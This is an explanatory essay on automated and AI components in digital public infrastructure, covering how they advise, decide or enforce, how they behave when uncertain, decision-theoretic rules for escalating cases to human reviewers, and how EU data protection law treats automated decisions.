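# Automated Decisions in Digital Public Infrastructure: Disclosing What AI Does, What Happens When It Is Uncertain, and How Cases Reach a Person

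## Digital public infrastructure and the roles AI plays in it

Digital public infrastructure (DPI) is the set of shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that many public and private services depend on. In a country with such systems, people use at least one of them when they open a bank account, claim a pension or pay a street vendor by phone, usually without noticing. Much of the software follows rules that programmers wrote by hand. A growing part consists of learned components, such as face matchers and fraud scores, whose behaviour developers fitted to data.

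Three facts about a learned component matter to the person it affects: whether it advises, decides or enforces; what it does when it is uncertain or cannot run; and how a case reaches a person who can change the outcome. These facts matter just as much for a hand-written rule. Several of the best-documented failures of automated government involved fixed rules and no machine learning.

Many services can depend on the same national identity check, so a person it wrongly rejects may not be able to go elsewhere, as a customer wrongly rejected by one shop's software could. *Avoiding the iron cage of AI technocracy*, a conference paper on AI in DPI, warns that people may be unable to opt out and that mistakes can deny them critical services.

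### The three layers

The usual reference for defining digital public infrastructure (DPI) is the *Outcome Document and Chair's Statement* (2023) from a meeting of ministers of the G20, a group of large economies. It describes DPI as "a set of shared digital systems that should be secure and interoperable" and that give access to services across a whole society. Interoperable systems can work together even if different organisations built them. The ministers called DPI an evolving concept that countries may adapt. An annex adds that "public" can refer to public benefit and access, which allows private companies to build and run parts of DPI.

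*Interactions Between Artificial Intelligence and Digital Public Infrastructure* (Nagar and Eaves, 2024) gives a working example of each layer. India's identity system, Aadhaar, has nearly 1.38 billion users, who use it to prove who they are and to open bank accounts. Brazil's payment system, Pix, is run by the central bank and transfers money instantly between two parties. Estonia's data exchange system, X-Road, lets agencies and companies send each other records securely, so an office can request a fact from another office instead of asking the citizen for a certificate.

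How common such systems are depends on how strictly one counts. Fetter, Rao and Eaves (2025), in *2025 State of DPI Report*, looked at 210 countries and found DPI-like digital identity in at least 64, payments in 97 and data exchange in 103. The DPI Map, the dataset behind these figures, applies a modest standard for digital identity. It counts a system if the country claims to have one, the system is active and lets people authenticate digitally, and at least two sectors use it. The World Bank's *Global Digital Public Infrastructure Program* (2026) is less positive, reporting that 2.9 billion people lack a digital ID for online transactions and that only 8 percent of lower-middle-income countries have payment systems that are both fast and inclusive. None of these criteria concerns AI, so a country's place on the map doesn't show which learned components its systems use.

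### Where the learned components sit

In the identity layer, the typical AI system is a face matcher. It turns two pictures, such as a selfie and the photograph on an identity record, into two lists of numbers and computes how similar the lists are. Somebody has to choose the similarity threshold above which the system treats the pictures as the same person. A low threshold produces more inclusion errors (accepting someone the system should have refused), because it admits more impostors. A high one produces more exclusion errors (refusing someone entitled), because it turns away more people who are who they claim to be. The matcher is often paired with a liveness check, which estimates whether the camera is pointed at a living face or at a printed photo, a mask or a replayed video. Nagar and Eaves report that Singapore's national identity system, Singpass, has begun to authenticate users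 with machine learning to defend against fraud.

Payment systems similarly use AI to score transactions for fraud. A model learns from past transactions, including some that customers later reported as fraud, and scores each new payment using details such as the amount, the hour, and whether the sender has paid this recipient before. In *Why AI needs digital public infrastructure to deliver for citizens*, Larson, Pande and Chatterjee want governments to build anomaly detection once, as a shared capability, and use it to protect both payments and benefits.

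Agencies that exchange data have to match records that belong to the same person, a task called record linkage. They often record names differently, so software has to estimate whether the M. Fernandes born on 3 May 1961 in the tax file is the Maria Fernandez born on 5 March 1961 in the pension file. A wrong link can attach one woman's income to another woman's claim, whether the software applies fixed rules or learns from examples.

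Other components are built on these layers. Governments in Asia and the Pacific already use AI-enabled systems to process applications and verify eligibility for benefits, according to the United Nations Development Programme's *AI for the Next Generation of Public Services* (2025). Denmark's Muni chatbot helps residents of 37 municipalities find digital services, and India is building Bhashini, a translation system for its many languages, to work with its other infrastructure. Agents do more than chatbots by retrieving files, filling in forms and changing records.

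Larson and colleagues, consultants at Boston Consulting Group, write that the combination of AI and DPI has nevertheless not "lifted off" at scale, because data remain scattered across agencies and the money goes to pilot projects. This is compatible with UNDP's account, because an agency can screen applications with its own model and files long before any national exchange supplies it with data.

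The Center for Digital Public Infrastructure's *DPI-AI Framework* (2026) is the most developed proposal for fitting these pieces together. The Center, a philanthropically funded body that advises governments, treats AI as an external layer that connects to identity, payments and data exchange through shared standards. The framework has three parts. An AI Block is a single capability, such as identity verification or translation, packaged so that other software can call it and auditors can inspect it. A DPI Workflow combines these blocks with policy rules, data access and human oversight. A Public Agent is the AI-enabled interface through which citizens or officials use the other two parts.

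Hilton, in *DPI in the AI Era*, gives an example of a workflow: a farmer applies for a climate subsidy. Today a caseworker often bridges the gaps by hand, checking the farmer's identity, copying data from one department's system into another's, and writing back with the result. A workflow would run those steps in a set order and keep a record of each. (Hilton's company, OpenFn, supplies software for this purpose, and the article argues for more of it.)

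The scheme is a proposal, not a description of any particular government's systems, but it helps show where to find the three facts. A block returns a number or a label. The workflow around it determines whether an official sees that result, whether a payment stops at once, and where the case goes if the block does not respond. A bank clerk can therefore treat a face matcher's result as advice while a benefits office uses the same matcher to decide cases, and the matcher's accuracy figures would not show the difference. A description can also become outdated. Biometric Update's *Center for DPI unveils framework for AI-ready nations* reports that the Center warns that blocks "can change behaviour over time, making one-time approval insufficient", and suggests continuous certification as one remedy.

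### Advising, deciding and enforcing

Suppose a bus driver sends a rental deposit at 10:40 p.m., from a phone he bought that week, to an account he has never paid before. His bank's fraud model gives the payment a fraud score of 83 out of 100.

A model plays an advisory role when a person weighs its output before deciding. This is the case if the 83 appears on an analyst's screen, and the analyst looks through the account history, perhaps phones the driver, and then releases or refuses the payment. Hilton describes a real arrangement of this type in Thailand. When a vulnerable child enters a crisis centre, the caseworker sees a government model's risk assessment next to the child's medical history, then decides what to do.

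Now suppose the bank has set its software to decline every payment above 80. The deposit bounces in under a second. This is a decisional role, in which the component's output settles the outcome without a person deciding the case. Somebody did choose the number 80, perhaps months earlier and for all customers together, but nobody decided about this driver and this landlord. (Data protection laws draw a line of their own around decisions made solely by automated means.)

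In the third version, the score also triggers a freeze on the driver's account. The component now has an enforcing role because it carries out the consequence itself. When the driver's wages arrive on Friday, he cannot use them. A declined payment blocks only one transaction, which he can try again in the morning. The freeze also blocks money unrelated to the suspicious transfer, and it lasts until somebody lifts it.

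In payments, software that declines a transfer blocks it at the same moment, so decision and enforcement are hard to separate. Elsewhere, enforcement comes later. For example, a model may find a claimant ineligible on Monday and an official may send the stop order on Thursday, which leaves three days for someone to catch a mistake. Enforcement can also occur without any automated decision, as when a bank's system carries out a freeze that a judge has ordered.

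### When the check is uncertain or cannot run

The driver's payment might instead come back with a score of 55, in a range where the model does little better than guessing. Or it might come back with no score, because the scoring service is down and an instant payment allows only seconds to wait. The system's next step is its fallback behaviour, and there are four possibilities.

When a fraud check does not finish with confidence, the bank can escalate, fail open or fail closed. Escalating means holding the payment and passing the case to a person with the authority to decide it, which works only if someone is at the fraud desk at twenty to eleven. Failing open means letting the payment through, and failing closed means refusing it.

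The system can also stay silent, giving no sign that it is uncertain. Suppose the phone is so new that the model received no device history, and the software filled the gap with an average value. The model returns 55, which looks like any other 55 and is well under the bank's limit of 80. The payment goes through, and neither the analyst nor the driver can tell that the number is based on a guess. Under fail open, the payment would also have gone through, but the bank would have treated the check as incomplete and could have gone back to it the next day. A chatbot also stays silent in this sense when it answers an unfamiliar question as fluently as a familiar one.

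Whether failing open is generous and failing closed is harsh depends on whose interest the check protects. If a thief is holding a driver's phone, a refusal protects the driver, but if the driver is holding it, he may lose a flat because of the refusal. Failing open can also be the harsher behaviour, as when a check must confirm a pensioner's death before the pension office stops paying. If this check fails open, the stop order goes through and a living person loses an income, whereas the pension continues if it fails closed. A disclosure that a system "fails open" is therefore incomplete until it states what passes through and who bears the loss if that was wrong. The harm from each behaviour also depends on how often the check fails and how easily somebody can reverse the result.

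Designers can put off the choice by building a second way to complete the check. The Centre for DPI's *About the DPI Wiki* (2024) advises governments to expect power cuts and connectivity gaps and to offer several modes of access, including signed QR codes that work offline. A fallback is then needed less often, but it is still needed because the second method can fail too, and the people for whom both fail are probably those with the oldest phones and the worst coverage.

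### Two routes to a person

One way a case can reach a human decision-maker is through internal escalation, where the system or an official starts the transfer. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes an agent that checks incoming applications for completeness against eligibility rules and automatically passes ambiguous or borderline files to human decision-makers for immediate and full review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI assurance in public services, surveys guidance in which the choice of outputs for human review depends on the use and the uncertainty. This guidance also includes tests of the handover and of the reviewer's capability.

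An external route starts when the affected person complains, appeals or asks for a review. India's instant payment system, the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), requires apps to accept complaints inside the app, and unresolved complaints can escalate to a process that the platform manages. Brazil's Pix has a special refund mechanism for certain fraudulent transfers. Porteous (2026) welcomes both in *No Digital Public Infrastructure Without Redress* but considers them too narrow because each covers only particular types of transaction.

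Singapore and Malaysia have built systems that trace stolen money and freeze suspicious accounts. Porteous's central observation is that a freeze opens a dispute, since somebody must still assign the loss and the account holder may contest the block. Porteous, whose firm advises governments on such matters, would therefore allow no new national system to go live without a working channel for complaints, rules on liability, and an appeal. The Freedom Online Coalition's *Governing Safe and Responsible AI in Digital Public Infrastructure* reports a similar but milder demand from participants at a February 2026 summit session in New Delhi, who said governments need mechanisms to review automated decisions and address the harm they cause.

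The internal and external routes cannot replace each other. The internal route catches cases that the system marks as doubtful. If the fraud model gives an honest payment 97 out of 100, the system does not mark it as doubtful, and only the driver has reason to object. The external route catches such errors if the driver learns that a decision took place, knows whom to ask, and has time to pursue it. Both routes must lead to someone who can change the decision, so a call-centre worker who can read out the status of a frozen account but cannot unfreeze it is not enough.

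### Declared and effective roles

An organisation can describe a component as advisory in good faith and still be wrong. The component's effective role, meaning the role it plays in practice, depends on what people do with its output.

If the bank's analyst receives 300 flagged payments in an eight-hour shift, each with a recommendation to refuse, the analyst has an average of 96 seconds per case. If the analyst follows the recommendation 298 times, the model's output is the decision for nearly everyone whose payment it flagged, even though its role is officially advisory.

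A high rate of agreement does not prove this by itself, because a careful analyst would also agree with a model that was nearly always right. A better measure is how many of the model's errors the analyst catches. Suppose the bank later finds that 30 of the 300 flagged payments were genuine. The analyst released only two payments, so he or she missed at least 28 of the 30 errors. To calculate this, the bank has to find out which of the payments it refused were genuine, and refused payments leave less evidence than completed frauds.

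Working conditions also encourage analysts to refuse payments. An analyst who releases a payment that turns out to be fraudulent will have to explain it, but one who refuses a genuine payment will probably hear nothing unless the customer complains. If the screen shows only the score and the amount, the analyst has little else to base a decision on.

Shared infrastructure is another reason a system's actual role can differ from its declared one. One bank may attach a warning flag to an account and intend it as advice to others. A second bank that receives the flag over the data exchange may have set its software to reject every flagged account. The first bank truthfully declared the flag advisory, but at the second bank it determines the outcome. The opposite also happens when staff distrust an automatic rejection so much that they reopen every case by hand.

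### Accountability and the places of disclosure

The standard account of accountability comes from the public administration scholar Mark Bovens, who in 2007 described it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must report and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. In the driver's case, the actor is the bank and the forum might be a financial ombudsman. The fraud model cannot be the actor because it cannot owe anyone a justification or pay compensation, so an organisation or official has to be.

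The account is hard to satisfy when applied strictly. A bank that publishes a description of its fraud model has informed people, but it has not yet justified freezing a particular customer's funds, and a reader of the description has no power to judge or penalize the bank. Official rules often give little detail about penalties. In one of the regimes that *Beyond accuracy* examines, the documents seldom specify what follows a failed check, though disciplinary action and lawsuits under equality law remain possible. In the European Union, member states set the fines for public bodies.

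Information about a component can appear in three places, each of which serves a different reader at a different time.

A public register lists the algorithmic or AI systems that government bodies use. Journalists, legislators and researchers can consult it before anything has gone wrong. An entry could state a component's role, its fallback behaviour and the route to a person, but only if the register's form has fields for them. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* (2026) found 23 distinct fields across the registers it compared, and only the United States inventory had one for an appeal mechanism. *Bureaucratic Silences* (2026), a study of Canada's register, found that many entries made no reference to uncertainty, and argues that the omission shifts responsibility onto people without acknowledging the shift. A register of government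 systems may also leave out the driver's bank because it is a private company, even though his payment travels over public infrastructure.

The person affected receives a notice at the time of the decision. The driver needs to know that an automated check froze his account, what he can do about it, and who has the authority to lift the freeze. A general description of fraud scoring would not help him. Without a notice, the external route mainly helps people who guess that it exists.

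A log is the record that the organisation keeps for investigators. It contains the score, the model version, the threshold in force, any missing inputs, and who reviewed the case and for how long. Much of this cannot go into a public register, since a published threshold would help fraudsters stay just below it, and some of it is the driver's private information. The United Nations framework *Universal DPI Safeguards* recommends both a public registry of how organisations use DPI and auditable data trails to support disputes. The log is the main evidence of the effective role and of silent failures. An ombudsman could learn from it that the device history was blank, or that the analyst who confirmed the refusal had the case open for eleven seconds.

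## When a system should decide, hand over, let through or refuse

Decision theory suggests choosing a fallback by estimating the loss from each action in the case at hand and taking the action with the smallest loss. Suppose a benefits office receives a claim for income support, and a model uses the office's records to estimate the probability p that the claimant is entitled. Refusing someone who is entitled causes a loss of 400, mostly in harm to that person. Paying someone who is not entitled causes a loss of 100. A review by an official causes a loss of 20, and we assume for now that it always gives the right answer. The figures are invented, and only their ratios matter.

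### Chow's rule

The theory grew out of work on machines that read printed characters. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, Chow (1970) described the best rule for "rejecting" doubtful cases, which in this literature means declining to classify them, not refusing anybody a service. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the idea to earlier work by Chow in 1957. In *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, Hellman and Raviv (1970) state the rule as rejecting a case when the probability of its most likely answer falls below a threshold, which depends on the penalty for a rejection relative to the penalty for an error. Under the version in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), if the penalty for a rejection is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the machine answers yes when the probability of yes is above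 0.8, answers no when it is below 0.2, and hands over everything in between.

The benefits office would have the same limits if each of its two mistakes meant a loss of 100 points. Because the losses differ, each limit needs its own calculation. The average loss from paying is 100 × (1 − p), since the office loses money only if the claimant is not entitled. The average loss from refusing is 400 × p. Compared with the 20-point loss from a review, paying has a lower average loss when p is above 0.80, and refusing does when p is below 0.05. Between those limits, the office should escalate.

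| p | Cost of paying | Cost of refusing | Cost of review | Cheapest action | Cheapest if nobody can review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 97 | 12 | 20 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.15 | 85 | 60 | 20 | Escalate | Refuse |
| 0.30 | 70 | 120 | 20 | Escalate | Pay |
| 0.70 | 30 | 280 | 20 | Escalate | Pay |
| 0.90 | 10 | 360 | 20 | Pay | Pay |

With no reviewer available, paying and refusing have the same expected loss at p = 0.20, so the office should pay everyone above that point. This includes the claimant at 0.30, who is probably not entitled. Paying 100 such claimants wastes 7,000, but refusing them all does 12,000 worth of harm to the 30 who are entitled.

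The calculation also shows that the need for review differs from uncertainty. Entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, is highest at a probability of 0.5 and falls equally on both sides. In the benefits office, a review saves the most at 0.20, where paying and refusing both cost 80. If the office used entropy to escalate only cases between 0.20 and 0.80, it would refuse the claimant at 0.15 without a review, at an avoidable cost of 40.

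### Coverage against error

Chow's rule requires the designer to specify how bad a wrong decision is compared with a rejection. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) points out that this is often hard to do meaningfully, for instance when an autopilot has to hand control back to a driver. In selective classification, the designer chooses a tolerable error rate instead. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure ranks cases by the model's confidence and uses a labelled sample to find a cut-off that keeps selective risk below the chosen rate.

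The method was tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, with a network that classified about 93.5 percent of them correctly. To keep the error under 1 percent, the network had to leave about a fifth of the test images undecided. With a 5 percent target, it left only 4 percent undecided. The error stays within the target with 99.9 percent probability, provided that new cases come from the same population as the sample.

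A designer can also fix the coverage and then minimise the error, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) calls the bounded-abstention model. This suits an office with a fixed number of officials, who can handle only a limited number of handovers.

Neither version distinguishes between kinds of error. If a national system runs a million checks a day, decides 98 percent of them automatically and gets 1 percent of those wrong, it produces 9,800 wrong outcomes a day that no official has looked at. At the benefits office's prices, these would cost 980,000 if they were all wrongful payments and 3.92 million if they were all wrongful refusals, but the published error rate would be the same.

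A confidence cut-off can also miss cases altogether. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates ambiguity, where the available facts do not settle the answer, from novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. More training data may not resolve ambiguity, because two claimants can have identical records but different entitlements when the deciding fact, perhaps an informal job, is not on file. Novelty is more dangerous because models often extrapolate badly. A claimant with a type of residence permit newer than the model's training data might get a p of 0.02. The office would then refuse the claim without any sign of trouble, and no threshold on p can prevent this.

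The usual way to catch novel cases is a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before it reaches the model. Hendrickx and colleagues note that such a filter works with any model and makes clear why a case was stopped. But because it does not use the model's output, it generally cannot catch ambiguous cases, so a careful designer would also need a check based on that output.

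### Reviewers who make mistakes

The rules so far assume that every handover carries the same penalty and ends well. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) showed in *Predict Responsibly* that rules with a fixed penalty for rejection are a special case of learning to defer, a wider problem in which the person who takes over is better at some cases than at others. In their example, a model that screens for melanoma is poor at recognising the unpigmented kind and would normally pass such cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at them, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

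Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, show that when only mistakes count, a system should hand a case over if the expert is at least as likely to be right as the model's best answer. They also explain why training the model first and adding the handover later can be a bad idea. A simple model fitted to two very different groups may fit neither. If the expert already handles one group well, it is better to fit the model mainly to the other.

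Now let the benefits office's reviewers err in 10 percent of cases, equally often for entitled and unentitled claimants. A review costs 20 plus a tenth of the cost of the possible mistake:

20 + 0.1 × [400p + 100(1 − p)] = 30 + 30p

Refusing now costs less than review below about 0.08, and paying costs less than review above about 0.54. The office should now pay the claimant at 0.70, whom it would have escalated to a perfect reviewer, because paying costs 30 and review costs 51. If the reviewers' error rate reached 37.5 percent, the escalation band would disappear, because review would never be the least expensive option.

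A reviewer is therefore useful mainly when they can find out something the model cannot. In income support this is often possible, since the official can telephone an employer or ask for a missing payslip. It is harder when the question is about the future. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025), a study of credit and reoffending predictions, notes that the official who takes over an uncertain case has no better access to the outcome than the model does.

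A reviewer's error rate also varies. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models human performance as changing with the amount of work already done, and keeps the share of cases that people handle between a lower and an upper limit. If the benefits office's reviewers err 20 percent of the time by late afternoon, the band at that hour should run only from about 0.12 to 0.38. This calculation still somewhat overstates how well reviewers perform, because it treats their mistakes as independent of the model's. In experiments, people often follow a model's advice when it is wrong.

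### More cases than reviewers

Even a low rate of uncertainty can send an unmanageable number of cases to human reviewers. If 2 percent of a million daily checks are uncertain, 20,000 cases a day need a person. A reviewer who spends twelve minutes on each case completes 40 in an eight-hour day, so the system needs 500 reviewers.

Suppose the office has 200 reviewers. They complete 8,000 cases a day, and the backlog grows by 12,000 a day. After twenty working days, 240,000 people are waiting, and anyone who joins the queue then will wait another thirty working days, even if the office handles cases strictly in the order they arrived. Managers could clear the daily intake by giving each reviewer 100 cases a day, but that leaves less than five minutes per case and probably raises the error rate, which makes review less worthwhile.

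Delay adds to the cost of review. If each working day without money costs an entitled claimant 2, a wait of thirty working days costs 60, and the expected cost of a perfect review rises from 20 to 20 + 60p, where p is the probability that the claimant is entitled. The office should then escalate only cases where p is between about 0.06 and 0.50. It should pay claimants above 0.50 at once, including some it would have reviewed if there were no queue.

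*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives a rule for when a language model should hand a question to a team of experts. The rule compares the expected loss from a wrong answer with the full loss from a handover, including the extra waiting it imposes on later cases. The threshold for handing over therefore depends on the backlog and the time remaining, and no more questions can be handed over when the queue is full. In tests on 50,000 medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts answered every referred question before the next one arrived. When experts were slower, it was essential for keeping losses low.

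With 200 reviewers, the national system has to decide at least 99.2 percent of its checks automatically. The 8,000 reviews would be best used on the cases where they save most. With perfect reviewers and no delay, a review saves 60 at p = 0.20 but only 5 at p = 0.75. The remaining uncertain cases would follow the rule for an office with no reviewer.

Escalation also leaves open whether the claimant is paid in the meantime. The office can pay while it checks or withhold the money until it has finished. If an office says it "escalates uncertain cases" but withholds payment for thirty days, then for the claimant the system is failing closed during that time.

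### When refusal is safe

Computer security has a well-known rule for cases that a system cannot settle, which is to deny access unless the system finds a reason to grant it. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 survey by Saltzer and Schroeder, calls this rule "fail-safe defaults" and lists it among eight design principles. They reasoned that if a faulty mechanism wrongly refuses a user, the user complains and somebody repairs it, but if it wrongly admits an intruder, normal use may never reveal the fault.

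This argument holds for files. An employee who cannot open a spreadsheet can call the administrator and open it an hour later, unchanged. The argument fails for food or income. A claimant may not know that a refusal was a mistake, or may not have the time and confidence to dispute it, so wrongful refusals can go undetected for months and look like savings in the office's accounts. Correcting a refusal later also does not undo a missed meal. India's ration shops, where a failed fingerprint match can leave a household without grain, are a much-studied example.

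Saltzer and Schroeder recognised that refusing access can do harm. They counted it as a security violation when an intruder stops an authorised user from reaching information, and they offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules. Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* illustrates a safe default with a shop's emergency exit, which keeps outsiders out but lets the people inside leave. Choosing that default required someone to decide first that being trapped in a fire is worse than theft.

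A benefits office can use the same cost figures to decide what to do when its identity check breaks down. It has no score for each claimant, but it knows roughly what share of them are entitled. If the share is 95 percent, paying everyone during the breakdown costs 5 per claim on average and refusing everyone costs 380, so the office should fail open and pay the claims. Refusing everyone is cheaper only if the entitled share falls below 20 percent.

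A security engineer would object that the share is not fixed, because once people learn that the office pays whenever the fingerprint reader is broken, some will break it. The objection is serious where an attacker can cause the failure and take a large sum before anyone notices. It is weaker for a monthly grain ration, and limits on the amount or on repeated use can contain much of the loss without refusing people whenever the power fails.

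### Testing the probabilities and the costs

All the thresholds assume that p is calibrated, meaning that about 85 in 100 claimants with a score of 0.85 are entitled. A model can be calibrated for the whole population but not for the groups within it. Suppose half of the claimants at 0.85 live in cities, where 95 percent of them are entitled, and half live in villages, where 75 percent are. The average is still 85 percent, but the villagers' true probability is below 0.80, so the office pays them without review when, given its costs, it should review their claims. In other cases the error disadvantages claimants. Sargeant and colleagues observe that developers rarely check calibration even for the whole population, let alone within groups.

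*Multiple Reject Thresholds*, a study of remote-sensing images, found that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the probabilities are wrong. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. An office can use these thresholds to compensate for a bias only if it knows about the bias.

That is difficult because the office learns the correct answer mainly in the cases it reviews. If it automatically pays everyone who scores above 0.80, it may never learn whether the model is right 85 percent of the time when it gives a score of 0.85. Saketos and colleagues had the same problem because their system received the correct answer only after an expert handled the question. An early run of good results could lead the system to accept a whole category of answers without review and stop collecting the evidence that would correct it. Their algorithm therefore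 uses a deliberately low estimate of the model's accuracy until experts have reviewed enough answers. A benefits office could do something similar by reviewing a random sample of its automatic payments and refusals.

Uncertainty also affects some groups more than others. Suppose a tenth of claimants have thin records, and the model is uncertain about 11 percent of them but only 1 percent of everyone else. The overall rate is still 2 percent, but claimants with thin records make up 11,000 of the 20,000 people in the day's queue. Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a process, which gives some people faster decisions and others slower, more variable ones, can amount to unlawful discrimination in the United Kingdom. They prefer to show the official every prediction, with a yellow flag on the uncertain ones, but leave open whether the flag improves decisions.

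The costs are at least as doubtful as the probabilities, partly because different people bear them. The claimant bears most of the 400, the treasury loses the 100, and the 20 comes out of the office's staff budget. A manager who looked only at that budget would refuse everyone, since refusals cost the office nothing. A manager who counted the claimant's loss at a quarter of its value would refuse everyone whose probability of being entitled was below 0.20, instead of below 0.05. That manager would think the threshold was balanced, but would turn away 150 entitled people without a review among 1,000 claimants at 0.15.

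Using a single figure of 400 also overlooks differences between claimants. A late payment is a nuisance for a household with savings, but the loss might be 4,000 for one about to lose its home, and the office should then refuse without review only below 0.005. Few models have this information, and to use it an office would have to ask people about their savings and rent arrears.

### Choosing by whether the harm can be reversed

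Because it is so hard to agree on how serious each harm is, some writers start with the simpler question of whether the harm could be undone. *Avoiding the iron cage of AI technocracy* calls its version the forgiveness factor. Under it, anyone adding AI to digital public infrastructure would consider what harm it might cause and how reversible that harm is, and would set safeguards, audits and means of challenge accordingly.

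*Metis AI* (2026) summarises the economic basis for this idea. Arrow and Fisher argued in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible and its consequences uncertain, keeping the choice open has a value of its own. Dixit and Pindyck extended this in 1994 to any irreversible, uncertain commitment whose timing can be chosen. An office applying this reasoning would delay any step it could not take back. For example, it would keep paying a pension while it checked a report that the pensioner had died, and it would freeze only the disputed sum in an account.

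The worked example can account for reversibility by lowering the cost of a wrongful payment. If the office can recover 60 of every 100 that it wrongly pays, at no further expense, a wrongful payment costs 40. The office should then pay everyone above 0.50 without review, and everyone above about 0.09 when no reviewer is available.

Software designers already use a version of the principle. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system that can browse websites and handle files. The system requires a person's approval for actions that are irreversible or hard to undo, such as submitting a form or buying something, and when it is unclear whether approval is needed. However, a language model determines when approval is needed, so the safeguard depends on the model correctly identifying irreversible actions.

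The judgement is harder still for public services, because an office may be able to reverse an action without undoing its effects on someone's life. Even recovering an overpayment, which can be refunded if it was a mistake, can do lasting harm. Bhardwaj's *Governments are rushing to embrace AI. They should think twice* describes how a risk-scoring system in the Netherlands picked out families as likely benefit fraudsters, and automated repayment orders then drove innocent households into financial ruin. Some children were separated from their parents. The repayment orders themselves followed fixed rules, not machine learning. Refunding the money years later would not undo what those families went through. So recovering the 60 that the office expects may do a poor household far more than 60 worth of harm.

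Decisions can also become harder to reverse over time. An office can correct a wrongful refusal fairly completely on the first day, less so after the claimant has borrowed at high interest, and hardly at all after an eviction. With a thirty-day queue, a decision that the office classified as reversible may become irreversible before anybody reads the file. The economic argument for waiting is of little help here because it applies to commitments that can be postponed, such as a repayment order, and the claimant's rent is still due while the office waits.

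Preferring the reversible mistake doesn't help when neither mistake can be reversed. Suppose a man asks to withdraw his pension savings to pay for urgent surgery, and the face matcher returns a doubtful result. The real pensioner may lose all his savings if the office pays an impostor, or his chance of treatment if it wrongly refuses him. The office could pay the hospital directly, which protects the savings from most thieves, or find a reviewer within the hour. If it can do neither, it has to estimate how likely the man is to be an impostor and decide how much each loss matters.

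## How laws and government rules treat the role of AI

Most laws base an office's duties on the part that software plays in a decision, though they differ on which uses trigger those duties. Few require the office to compare the losses from its possible mistakes. A benefits office may owe a claimant a human review if it uses a model to refuse the claim automatically, but not if an official signs the refusal after considering the model's score. The software's role also affects what the office must disclose, and whether it must tell the claimant, a regulator or the public.

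### Decisions that software makes alone

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the European rule on automated decisions to a French law of January 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour solely by automated processing. The European Union broadened the idea in a 1995 directive and then in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

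Article 22 applies when a decision about a person is based solely on automated processing and has a legal effect or affects the person to a similar degree. Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect, and automatically refusing an online credit application is the standard example of a similar effect. An organisation may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. These conditions are stricter for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity.

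An organisation that relies on a contract or consent to justify an automated decision must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain its own suitable safeguards. Benefits offices usually act under a law, so a claimant's route to a person may depend more on national legislation than on the safeguards listed in Article 22.

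The article applies to fixed rules as well as learned components, since both are automated processing. It is harder to settle what "solely" means. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement must be meaningful, not "a token review". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The hurried bank analyst who followed the model 298 times out of 300 might not meet that standard, in which case the bank's refusals would count as solely automated even though a person confirmed each one.

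How the guidelines apply depends on the role the software actually plays in a decision, but a regulator has to establish that role from logs, staffing figures and interviews. The person affected usually sees only a letter with an official's name on it. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that many risks of discrimination are much the same whether a decision is fully or partly automated. Officials may follow a computer's advice because it seems infallible, or because doing so reduces their responsibility.

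### Scores, explanations and blocked accounts

Often one organisation produces a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated how likely people were to repay their debts and sold the results to lenders. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA to explain her score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision.

In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can be an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. Under the opposite ruling, SCHUFA, the credit agency, would have owed no explanation because it had not made the lending decision, and the bank could not have explained a score it had not calculated.

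The court's reasoning could apply to shared infrastructure. A payment network that supplies fraud scores as advice may itself be making automated decisions if most banks block every account above a certain score. But the court set no numerical test for "strongly", and a supplier may not know how its customers use its scores.

The GDPR also requires organisations to tell people when they use automated decision-making, and to give them meaningful information about its logic and consequences. The court explained this duty in February 2025, in a case involving the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. The agency could not refuse to answer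 by claiming a trade secret. It had to submit the disputed information to an authority or court, which would weigh the customer's right to an explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. Rijo reports that an Austrian court applied this guidance in May 2025 and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply the information.

The judgment's reasoning might extend to fallback behaviour, although the case did not concern it. If the software replaced missing data with an average, that substitution was part of the procedure actually applied. A customer who learned of it could show that the average did not fit them, which is hard to do with only a general description of the model.

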